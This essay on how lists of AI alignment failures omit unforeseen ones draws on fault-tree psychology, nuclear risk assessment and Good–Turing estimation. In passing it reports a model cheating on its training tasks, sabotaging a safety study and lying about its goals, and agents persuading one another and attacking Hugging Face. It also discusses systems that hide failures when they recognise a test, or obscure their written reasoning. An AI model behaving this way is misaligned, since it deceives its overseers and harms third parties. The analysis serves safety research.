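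When Karnofsky wrote, the most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. He thought this was fortunate because it gave a system few opportunities to score better by deceiving people, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. The learned cheating that Anthropic reported in 2025 suggests that it has got worse.

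Karnofsky also objects to the standard people use to judge the prospects. He thinks that most successful human efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from close up. A bednet with gaping holes may still help, and even if it doesn't, the person under it may not get malaria.

### The rocket and its critics

Yudkowsky accepts that he must be wrong about something, but he said in a 2023 interview that this would help only if the problem were easier than he thinks. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time. The builders will naturally be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the rocket therefore went twice as high on half the fuel and was easier to steer than they had feared.

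Yudkowsky allows that such a surprise could happen and calls it a positive model violation, meaning an event that contradicts his picture of the problem and makes the problem easier. He has also called it a miracle, though he meant only that it would surprise him, not that its probability was negligible. Good news can be surprising without being a violation. Winning the lottery is surprising but fits how people think lotteries work, whereas winning without a ticket would show that they were wrong. If many AI researchers independently switched to safety work, Yudkowsky could be surprised and still be right about alignment. If AI systems turned out to be naturally corrigible, his picture of them would be wrong. Nobody understands future AI as well as people understand lotteries, so some violations are likely, but we can't infer from this whether they will be good or bad.

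A comment published with *Transcript*, the text of a question-and-answer session that followed the interview, compares surviving AGI to solving an engineering problem. If the problem is weirder than you expected, it is still an engineering problem, and almost all sets of actions still don't lead to the outcome you want. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty alone is reassuring. An archer who learns that the wind is stronger than she thought, but not its direction, should not expect to hit the target more often.

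One critic objected that the rocket comparison misdescribes how people judge difficulty in advance, because they think of a problem first and then look for a solution. A rocket engineer might foresee that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but not that somebody could invent much better heat-resistant tiles. It isn't unusual to overlook a clever solution in this way, and an engineer who does so will be too pessimistic.

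People look for a solution only after noticing the problem, so when someone writes a list of failures, the search for solutions has had less time than the search for problems. Some of the listed failures will therefore look harder to solve than they are. The list will also miss some problems, so a risk estimate based on it could be too high or too low. But the possibility of unforeseen solutions is a good reason not to treat the estimated risk from the listed failures as a minimum for the total risk.

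A defender of the comparison replied that Yudkowsky was making a narrower point, that it would be strange for builders to solve a problem by accident without realising it. The defender added that lamp makers took decades to change to tungsten filaments, even though they were looking for a good material. The critic answered that Yudkowsky was talking about whether the world would solve the problem at all, and that people would be looking for solutions deliberately. The defender then conceded that the argument was odd in one respect. People normally find their own projects harder than they expected, but Yudkowsky was judging other people's projects, and outsiders often overestimate the difficulty.

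Other critics said that Yudkowsky is less like the engineer than like a bystander who gives several reasons why the rocket cannot fly, so if one of those reasons turns out to be wrong, we should think the rocket more likely to fly. That seems right unless the bystander has other grounds for thinking flight almost impossible, such as how few designs fly at all. Yudkowsky has similar grounds for pessimism about alignment, because he thinks good outcomes are a small target.

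The size of the target is an open question. Yudkowsky often compares training with natural selection, which gave humans goals other than the one it selected for. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers can deliberately shape training. If people bred humans for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully, he expects it would work until their abilities were far beyond those of anyone alive. One critic of Christiano replied that the people being bred might learn to game the test, and that friendly humans may be much easier to breed than friendly AIs are to train. Neither comparison is strong evidence about systems that don't start with a human brain. But they do show that judging the rocket builders' chances requires an estimate of the target's size, which the rocket story takes for granted.

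One problem in machine learning turned out to be easier than experts expected. Classical learning theory predicted that very large neural networks would memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, but they did well on new ones, and theorists later revised their assumptions. However, many people had tried other ways of making computers capable, and most of those hadn't worked very well. Researchers could also tell within days whether a network worked, because the problem was one of capability. A network that only appears to share its makers' goals would pass the same tests.

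### Whether a solution has to cover every failure

One failure may be enough for a catastrophe, so a solution seems to need to deal with every possible failure, including those nobody has listed. Having several lines of research helps a lot, but unlisted failures take away much of the benefit. Suppose there are twenty possible failures and five lines of research, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of dealing with any given failure. The chance that a particular line deals with all twenty is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 48 per cent. If there are also ten unlisted failures, the chance that at least one line deals with all thirty is 19 per cent.

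That calculation assumes that developers have to rely on one line of research. If they can apply all five to the same system, a failure gets through only if all five miss it, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. Even with thirty failures, the chance that any gets through is about 0.03 per cent. An incomplete list of failures could therefore be fatal or nearly harmless, depending on whether the remedies can be combined and whether they fail independently.

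The five remedies probably don't fail independently, any more than the seven hidden keys did in Yudkowsky's dialogue. A system that successfully hides its aims might defeat behavioural tests, red-teaming and AI watchdogs at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all five share some weakness, the risk is at least 20 per cent, however well each does separately. Karnofsky's bednet analogy makes sense when the remedies have different weaknesses, while Yudkowsky's worry applies when they share one.

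A single solution can also address many failures at once, as password hashing and blinding show. But nobody has an equally general method for giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and Christiano agrees that no plan he knew of in 2022 was particularly likely to work without many changes along the way.

### Remedies that nobody planned

The experiment that revealed emergent misalignment also provided a clue to a remedy. Training on insecure code did not cause this misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for the code for teaching purposes.

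Researchers developed this into a method called inoculation prompting, in which they ask for or permit the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn a broader lesson from it. When Anthropic's researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it mostly did not go on to sabotage and deception. Strict instructions not to cheat had made sabotage and deception worse.

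This is a fairly good example of an unforeseen solution. Someone listing precautions against cheating in 2024 is unlikely to have suggested giving the model permission to cheat, which is nearly the opposite of the obvious rule. The solution took almost no resources and appeared within months of the problem. This fits Christiano's expectation that researchers would learn from experiments and failures.

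But the method has limits that a rocket flying on half the fuel would not have. It prevents the cheating from spreading but doesn't stop the cheating itself. Researchers have to know which behaviour to permit, so they can't use it against a failure nobody has noticed. It may also leave some misbehaviour hidden, as the earlier warning about conditional misalignment implies. Researchers found the remedy after the failure, in a model that could not do much harm, and they could run the experiment again.

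Written reasoning is a different sort of lucky find. Many models now reason in words before they answer. Developers encouraged this because it improves the answers, but it also lets people read at least some of what the model is considering. Yudkowsky had argued that too much of human thinking is hidden for a powerful system to learn it by imitation. Christiano thought this fairly plausible but not obvious, and gave weight to the progress of language models. Systems that solve hard problems partly by writing in ordinary language are closer to what Christiano thought possible.

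Readable reasoning exposed the Anthropic model that lied to a user about its goals, and it helped investigators work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For someone who had expected capable AIs to be completely opaque, readable reasoning probably counts as a small positive model violation. The written reasoning may leave out much of what a network is doing.

Developers could also lose this advantage by using it carelessly. Karnofsky warns that training AIs on their own internal states may teach them to manipulate or obscure those states. Similarly, if developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, training will favour both models that stop cheating and models that cheat without mentioning it. Pressure to make reasoning shorter and use less compute could also unintentionally make it harder to read. Because a solution found by accident can also be lost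 by accident, developers who rely on it have to keep checking that it still works.

Somebody also has to use the remedy. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Christiano thinks this sort of problem is serious because he expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Since an unforeseen failure can happen in a single careless laboratory, an unforeseen solution that only some laboratories adopt may not be enough unless it also helps them protect everyone else from the rest.

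### Arriving in time

A solution can't help if it arrives after an irreversible failure. Christiano and Karnofsky both expect rapid progress, so neither can reply that there will be plenty of time. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable in years rather than decades, and possibly in only months. Karnofsky mentions an analysis implying that AI could go from roughly human ability to something far more capable within months.

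He replies that months could be enough for a great deal of work if AIs do it. He adds that alignment research would not have to keep pace with capabilities research for long, because one strong demonstration of danger or one method that works at every scale could be decisive. This gives people looking for solutions an advantage, since a single success can have a lasting benefit if the method keeps working as systems improve.

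Whether a solution arrives before a catastrophe depends on the relative speed of the research leading to each. Suppose a decisive solution would take ten years to arrive on average and a catastrophe twenty, and the yearly chance of each stays constant until it happens. The solution then comes first two times out of three. If AI makes both arrive ten times sooner, the average waits shrink to one year and two, but the odds stay the same. If AI makes the catastrophe arrive ten times sooner but the solution only three times sooner, the solution comes first 38 per cent of the time.

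Christiano argues that AI research and alignment research will speed up together. He expects AIs to get gradually better at generating ideas and finding faults in them, and he thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can greatly accelerate alignment research too. A critic replied that these skills might not arrive together, because progress may be much easier to specify in AI research, where one can measure whether a model does better on a task, than in alignment research, where a model that only appears to succeed is part of the problem. The critic also thought that AIs could become able to improve AI early, before they are much use elsewhere.

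Even if both kinds of research accelerate equally, laboratories will still need time to test a new method, competitors to adopt it, and governments to write rules. Karnofsky thinks fewer difficulties would arise if progress came mainly from running more AIs of about human ability, rather than from making each one cleverer. People could then keep using methods that work at human level while the amount of research grew. He does not claim to know that progress will take this course.

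### Who does the searching

Yudkowsky's lists are long partly because he assumes that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and that it would need to find only one. Karnofsky and Christiano reply that people can also use AIs to search for weaknesses, by training them to find flaws in one another's work. Both sides would be looking for the same weaknesses, so the outcome depends on whether the defenders search earlier and more thoroughly, and on whether their AIs are really trying to help them.

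The evidence on that last point is mixed. Anthropic's cheating model sabotaged the safety study it was helping with. The researchers caught it, but they had trained the model to cheat and knew to look. The agents that attacked Hugging Face persuaded one another more easily than is desirable in AIs meant to monitor each other. But they were working on related tasks, and nobody had trained them to oppose each other. Christiano's proposal depends on training that keeps selecting for AIs that raise good objections, not on AIs having a reason to report each other.

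People also have to recognise a good solution when an AI offers one. Christiano claims that checking a solution is much easier than producing one. That fits mathematics, where anyone patient enough can check a formal proof line by line. A critic answered that most reasoning isn't like that, because to judge a complicated informal argument, the reader may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which they can't get from any single step. Yudkowsky likewise doubts that people could verify an AI's most important contributions.

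AI systems may also be better at fixing problems than at foreseeing them. Leading models did about as well as guessing on Chen and colleagues' forecasting test. But a system can help repair a failure it did not predict, which is roughly what human researchers did with emergent misalignment. Such a repair is possible only if someone notices the failure and survives it.

Yudkowsky thinks the plan fails for a more basic reason. He says that alignment research good enough to save the world is such powerful work that any AI able to do it would be dangerous, so no system weak enough to be safe could do it. Christiano expects AIs to become useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous, partly because they are fast and cheap and so can contribute a lot even while they are worse than people at many things. He acknowledges that this doesn't remove the problem, since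 there is no obvious reason why AIs should solve alignment if people can't.

Yudkowsky also expects people to find a solution that he doesn't describe. He thinks humanity should stop, find ways to increase human intelligence, and then return to alignment. When somebody asked how these smarter people would solve it, he answered that they could solve it however they liked, and that a group that still needed his hints should wait and become smarter. Christiano wants him to accept this kind of claim about future researchers, but Yudkowsky makes it only for researchers who have been given more ability and more time.

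## Estimating how much a list leaves out

The worked examples so far assumed a 20 per cent chance that unlisted failures would cause a catastrophe, but that figure was invented. The real risk is hard to estimate because nobody has described the failures it comes from. The simplest method is to show a list to people who know the subject and ask how much it leaves out. Psychologists tried this in the 1970s with a list of reasons why a car won't start, and even professional mechanics did badly.

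### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, and engineers use it to estimate how likely the failure is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew several versions of a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. They asked college students how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for. Two more groups saw trees that lacked three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

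The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of the delays to the starting system, 14.4 per cent to the ignition, 5.1 per cent to mischief and 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". Students who saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should have added those shares to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8 per cent, but they gave it 14 per cent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for all the groups, including a later one of professional mechanics.

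| Who estimated | Branches removed | Share given to other problems | Share the full tree implied | Portion of the missing share they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The rest of the missing share went to the branches that were still listed. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent, although nothing about batteries had changed.

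The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing branches' share to "other problems", while the students moved only 16 per cent. But just 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The mechanics still gave "other problems" less than half the share they should have.

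In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This second finding may matter more for lists of AI failures. Somebody who reads a short list will probably neglect what it omits and also give a lower estimate of the total risk.

The experiment has one large limitation as a guide to unknown unknowns, which is that it measured how far people neglect problems they already know about, such as flat batteries, when nobody mentions them. No one can run the same experiment on failures that nobody has thought of, because there is no full tree to compare with. People who forget to allow for a flat battery probably also allow too little for problems nobody has imagined. But the results don't provide a correction factor. The two groups of students would have had to multiply their figure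 for other problems by 3.3 and 2.7, and the mechanics by 2.1, and these factors depend on which branches the researchers happened to cut.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Slovic and colleagues attributed the neglect to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But the students may have assumed that the tree included the main causes, which is usually a sensible assumption. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by giving people cover stories that made the tree more or less credible. They found that credibility caused none of the neglect. Availability caused most of it, and ambiguity added to it when people couldn't tell which branch a cause belonged to. A corroded cable, for example, might count as a battery problem or an ignition problem.

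*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a different account. In five studies, people's probabilities were biased towards an equal share for each category they were shown, as if they had started by treating all the categories alike and then adjusted too little. The bias was smaller in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. The paper argues that availability and ambiguity can't fully explain the bias.

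The drift can't fully explain the car results either. With four branches, an equal share is 25 per cent, so an estimate that drifts towards it from 46.8 per cent should stay above 25, but the students' figure was 14. Probably both effects influenced the students, and they would have given other problems even less without the drift towards equal shares.

Asking people to think of causes missing from a list can make them neglect those causes even more. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who had to produce many extra reasons for a fault gave lower estimates for other problems than people who had to produce few. They found the longer task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such reasons were rare. This happened with people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. So a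 workshop that asks newcomers for twenty unlisted AI failures may leave them more confident that the existing list is complete if they struggle to think of them.

People can also make the opposite error and assign too much probability to whatever the list spells out. *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so their estimate for an event rises when its description breaks it into parts. With the car trees, Slovic and colleagues report that a set of problems seemed to cause about 30 per cent more failures when it appeared as two branches rather than one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. Dai will have raised some readers' estimates of certain AI risks just by listing them as separate numbered items.

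These errors distort estimates of AI risk in different directions, and which error is larger probably depends on the list. Kokotajlo's three forecasters almost certainly didn't neglect their catch-all, "other goals", although their estimates didn't have to add up to 100 per cent. A panel can measure how badly it neglects omissions by repeating the car experiment on itself, hiding a third of the list from half its members and comparing the two groups' answers.

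### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

For fifty years, nuclear engineers have had to estimate the gaps in their lists of possible failures, because regulators want to know how likely a reactor is to melt down. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with failure rates for pumps, valves and operators to calculate the chance of a serious accident.

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns whether the model describes the plant correctly. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. In a draft of the guidance, the NRC gave two examples of completeness uncertainty: phenomena that nobody has recognised (unknown unknowns), and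 factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for including (known unknowns).

The guidance doesn't give a figure for what nobody has recognised. It recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that operators notice an omission when it begins to show. This approach makes sense for reactors, which give many small warnings for each large accident, but less sense for deciding in advance whether a system is safe enough to switch on.

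The error bands in the commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study were too narrow. The study set them by a procedure that psychologists had already found unreliable. When people set a range that they think has a 98 per cent chance of containing the true value, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. A review committee wrote in 1978 that it was "certain that the error bands are understated", but said it couldn't tell by how much.

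Engineers had also overlooked ways for safety systems to fail together. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the builders hadn't kept the systems' electrical cables apart. An analyst who assumed the five would fail independently would have thought it almost impossible to lose them all.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melt. Five large reactors have had core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right and the melts independent, the probability of five or more would have been about 0.4 per cent.

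But the melts weren't all independent, because one tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. If the American study was right, the probability of three or more separate accidents was about 8 per cent. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the study didn't consider. American reactors have had one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's estimate implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one. The estimate was probably several times too low, but half a century of operation isn't enough to be sure.

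The American space shuttle is a clearer example. Before the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while some NASA engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Its analysts later recalculated the risk of the earliest flights, including hazards discovered since, and got roughly 1 in 10. Some safety analysts now add a margin to the calculated risk of a new system, based on how far past estimates for spacecraft, reactors and aircraft fell short.

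A margin like this is the most practical method engineering offers. It assumes that a new list leaves things out, as earlier lists did, and estimates how much from what those lists missed. Nobody can do the same for catastrophes caused by AI, because there have been none to compare with the predictions.

### Why evidence can't be weighed against "something else"

Without a record, a forecaster could try starting from a rough guess about the unlisted part and correcting it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. For each hypothesis, you multiply its prior probability (how likely you thought it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true). Then you scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

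The philosopher Abner Shimony called "something not on this list" the catch-all hypothesis. A forecaster can give it a prior, but it has no likelihood because it is a bundle of unspecified possibilities and makes no particular prediction.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program was failing. The figures in this example are invented. One hypothesis, with a prior of 50 per cent, is that the agent seeks high scores for their own sake, which would give a 40 per cent chance of this behaviour. Another, with a prior of 30 per cent, is that it misread its instructions, which would give a 10 per cent chance. The catch-all has the remaining 20 per cent. The table shows how probable each hypothesis is after the deletion, depending on the likelihood you make up for the catch-all.

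| Likelihood assumed for the catch-all | Seeks high scores | Misread instructions | Something not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| 100% | 47% | 7% | 47% |

In every row, seeking high scores is 6.7 times as probable as misreading the instructions. We can therefore use evidence to rank the listed hypotheses, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that scientists should be content with that. A ranking may be enough for choosing between two repairs, but not for deciding whether to release the agent, because the danger may lie in the last column, where the probability ranges from zero to nearly half.

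Reassuring evidence has the same problem. Suppose a system has a 70 per cent chance of being well aligned, a 10 per cent chance of having a listed failure and a 20 per cent chance of having an unlisted one. The company's tests catch nine in ten listed failures, and the system passes every test. The probability of a listed failure drops to about 1 per cent. If the tests would also have caught nine in ten unlisted failures, the probability of an unlisted failure drops to 2.7 per cent. If they would have caught none, it rises to 22 per cent, because the tests have ruled out most of the listed failures and none of the unlisted ones.

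A result that was very improbable under every listed hypothesis is a good reason to suspect that the list lacks something. Emergent misalignment was such a result in early 2025. How strongly to suspect a gap still depends on how probable the result would be if the true hypothesis were unlisted, and somebody has to make up that number. When somebody does think of the missing hypothesis, they also have to decide how much belief to take from the others, which is a general problem in reasoning under ignorance.

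### Counting kinds that have appeared once

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of seeing something new without describing it. During the Second World War, Alan Turing needed to estimate the frequency of items in a German codebook, including those that hadn't yet appeared in any intercepted message. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant at Bletchley Park, published the method in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next case is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases seen so far.

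A laboratory might record 200 incidents of misbehaviour by a model, sort them into kinds, and find that twelve kinds occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a kind not yet recorded is then about 12/200, or 6 per cent.

The method works because the next incident should be about as likely to be new to the laboratory as the last of the 200 incidents would be if they were put in random order. That last incident would be new only if no other incident was of its kind. This is true of 12 of the 200, so the probability is 6 per cent.

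Suppose each incident has probability *p*ᵢ of being of kind *i*. After *n* incidents, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is the sum over all kinds of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, because the next incident must be of that kind and all the earlier ones of others. The expected share of incidents whose kind has occurred exactly once is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1). The exponents differ only by one, which hardly matters when *n* is large, so this share can be used to estimate the chance of a new kind without knowing how many kinds there are or how likely each one is.

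This estimate is rough because the sample is small. If eight other kinds had occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1 to 11 per cent.

The estimate also applies only to the next incident. It doesn't give the number of kinds still to be found, which could be a few or thousands of very rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for that number by dividing the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 144/16, so at least nine kinds are missing.

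When there are no incidents to count, the overlap between two lists can help estimate how much they leave out. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Yudkowsky's list of about 20 difficulties included about half of the ten on Christiano's. It may also have included about half of all serious difficulties, which would put the total at about 40. The two lists together contain about 25, so about 15 would be on neither.

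The estimate of 15 is unreliable and could be too high or too low. It assumes that the two men came up with their difficulties independently. They read the same literature, so they will tend to think of the same difficulties and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. But Christiano was writing to show how much Yudkowsky had left out, so he may have favored examples missing from Yudkowsky's list, which would make it too high. The method also can't account for difficulties that neither man had the concepts to describe.

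### Software testing and language models

Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, has applied Good–Turing to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. In 2018 he compared fuzzing to an ecologist sampling species, where each input is a sample and each path through the program's code is a species. If 40 paths have each appeared only once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 40 in a million. If there have been no crashes so far, this is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input finds a bug, since an input that reveals a new bug will normally take a new path. A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

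In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues reported that the method badly understates the risk when used with the more effective modern tools. When an input reaches new code, these tools keep it and make variations on it, so their chance of reaching a particular bug goes up as they work. A tester who relies on the usual estimates may therefore stop far too early. The researchers proposed corrected estimators, which are possible because they know how the tools change their behaviour.

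In September 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues used Good–Turing estimation to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. If 20 per cent of the birthdays of little-known people in a model's training text appear there exactly once, then by Good–Turing about 20 per cent of such birthdays don't appear at all. A model can only guess at these, so Kalai and his colleagues expect one trained purely to predict text to get at least about 20 per cent of all such birthdays wrong.

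In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic tackled a problem closer to alignment. They tried to forecast behaviour too rare to show up in tests but frequent enough to occur among the billions of questions that users ask. They used extreme value statistics, which engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from thirty years of records, and their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. They first had to specify which behaviour to forecast, such as help with making a dangerous chemical, so their method can predict a listed failure that hasn't yet appeared but can't detect an unlisted one.

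A laboratory could apply Good–Turing to alignment failures by running the same automated audit on one model thousands of times and sorting every misbehaviour by kind. If 15 kinds have occurred exactly once among 500 misbehaviours, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the next misbehaviour will be of a new kind, and further auditing of the same sort is unlikely to find many more. This estimate would be a sensible basis for deciding when to change the audit.

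### Where the counting fails

The 3 per cent doesn't measure how much is missing from the list altogether, because Good–Turing assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The next case that people care about may be a much more capable system in a situation where it could do real harm. Yudkowsky's system with a real option to kill its programmers can't occur among present incidents, so it doesn't affect the count of kinds seen once or anything else in the formula.

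Some systems also conceal their failures. A system that behaves well because it has recognised a test adds no incident to the record, and if developers only audit, the lack of incidents will look like evidence that they have found nearly every failure. Training changes the system between one count and the next, a problem similar to the learning that misled Böhme's testers.

The formula also does not account for severity. If there is a 6 per cent chance that the next incident is of a new kind, that could be a new way of flattering users or a new way of taking over a datacentre. A few accidents often cause most of the total harm. If unlisted failures follow the same pattern, a laboratory will learn almost nothing about the few severe ones by counting a thousand harmless ones.

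Estimates from public data also depend on what counts as one case. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each were a separate incident in the imaginary laboratory's file, the total would rise from 200 to about 900 and the estimate would fall from 6 per cent to 1.3 per cent, without anyone learning anything new. The estimate also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. If all 12 kinds seen once were filed under "deception" and other familiar headings, it would be zero. Startling results are more likely to be published, so published failures include too many kinds that have occurred once, and the estimate from them will be too high.

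### Ord's figures

When there is nothing suitable to count, people rely on judgment. The best-known estimate of unforeseen risk made this way comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the chance that various things will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused risks at about 1 in 30 each. He gives about 1 in 50 to other human-caused risks, which people have named but he doesn't estimate individually. Nuclear war and climate change get only about 1 in 1,000 each.

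Ord's 1 in 30 covers all the unforeseen dangers to humanity's future that people might create, such as a technology no one has yet invented. An unforeseen way for AI to go wrong would belong under his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, so the 1 in 30 is not an estimate of what lists of alignment failures leave out. He judged the AI risk as a whole rather than adding up a list of failure modes, so the 1 in 10 already includes whatever he thought about the missing ones.

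He takes unforeseen risks seriously because scientists listing the existential risks of the following century in 1930 would have missed most of the ones that now worry people. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, genetic engineering came later still, and nobody discussed the dangers of AI seriously until the 1950s. This history is good evidence about lists of technologies but weaker evidence about lists of AI failures, because AI already exists and the open question is how it can fail.

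A closer parallel is nuclear winter. From 1945 people worried that nuclear weapons might end humanity, but researchers only realised in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a famine. Ord thinks the earlier worry was reasonable even though nobody had found the right mechanism. An estimate made in 1960 from a list of mechanisms would have left out what is now the main one. Someone judging nuclear war as a single item might have come closer by allowing for what they didn't understand. This supports Ord's way of judging AI as a whole, though nobody can check where the figure came from.

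Estimates of the risk from unforeseen causes rest on judgement and differ widely. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, in a 2015 report on global risks, gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe within a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Ord's figure would have been higher if he did not expect the world to take better precautions as more people come to care about such risks.

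He has also pointed out why newly recognized risks may look too large. If you knew nothing of the past, an asteroid impact would seem a very plausible way for humanity to die out, but humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries without one killing everyone. If the chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion. This calculation doesn't require a list of dangers, because surviving for 2,000 centuries means surviving every natural danger, including those nobody has noticed. A similar calculation for advanced AI would be far better than anyone's judgment, including Ord's, but it isn't available because humanity hasn't yet lived with advanced AI for even one century.

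### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord has also worked on a more general way to allow for omissions. In 2010, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, he considered experts who calculate that some disaster is extremely unlikely. Their answer is really the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound, and it might not be. A theory may be wrong, a model may leave something out, or someone may have slipped in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

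**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given that A is true.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. John Holdren made the same complaint about reactors in 1976. He thought serious errors in a safety analysis were so probable that they made the tiny calculated chance of an accident meaningless.

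The 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo is a good example of a flawed argument. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15. Their arithmetic was correct, but they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, so they left out a reaction that added a great deal to the yield.

The formula applies to a list of AI failures if A is the statement that the list contains everything that matters. It also covers errors other than missing entries, and allowing for these can lower the estimated risk. Someone whose argument gives a 90 per cent chance of ruin might think the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 20 per cent. Their overall figure should be 76 per cent. Soares similarly leaves some probability for his whole model being off-base.

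The formula requires a value for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. This is the catch-all hypothesis again, and the value can't be calculated. P(not A) is a little easier to estimate because there are records of how often careful arguments have turned out wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered the rate at which journals retract papers, which is only a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

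The formula is most useful when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose a company reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that its new system will cause a catastrophe. If you think there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious gap in its reasoning, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if there is one, the risk is about 1 in 900. A second safety argument, independent of the first and just as good, would lower the risk to about 1 in 8,000, because the chance of both failing is 1 in 2,500. But if both arguments start from the same list of failure modes, a failure missing from the list undermines both, so the second argument lowers the risk very little.

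## What ignorance by itself implies about the risk

People who count incidents or study past accidents are trying to reduce their ignorance about unlisted failures. Others draw conclusions from the ignorance itself. Some of them find it reassuring, because if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can predict that it will be a disaster. Some find it alarming, because they think AI can go badly in far more ways than it can go well.

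### Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody has been good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical technology. When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific revolution and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, meaning that people should treat every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He therefore sees human extinction as one distant possibility among many, which should not impress people much.

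He also suggests why people who discuss the subject at length become gloomy. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, while it is hard to picture how a whole society would hold together. If he is right, lists of failures will grow faster than lists of good outcomes even when failures and good outcomes are equally likely.

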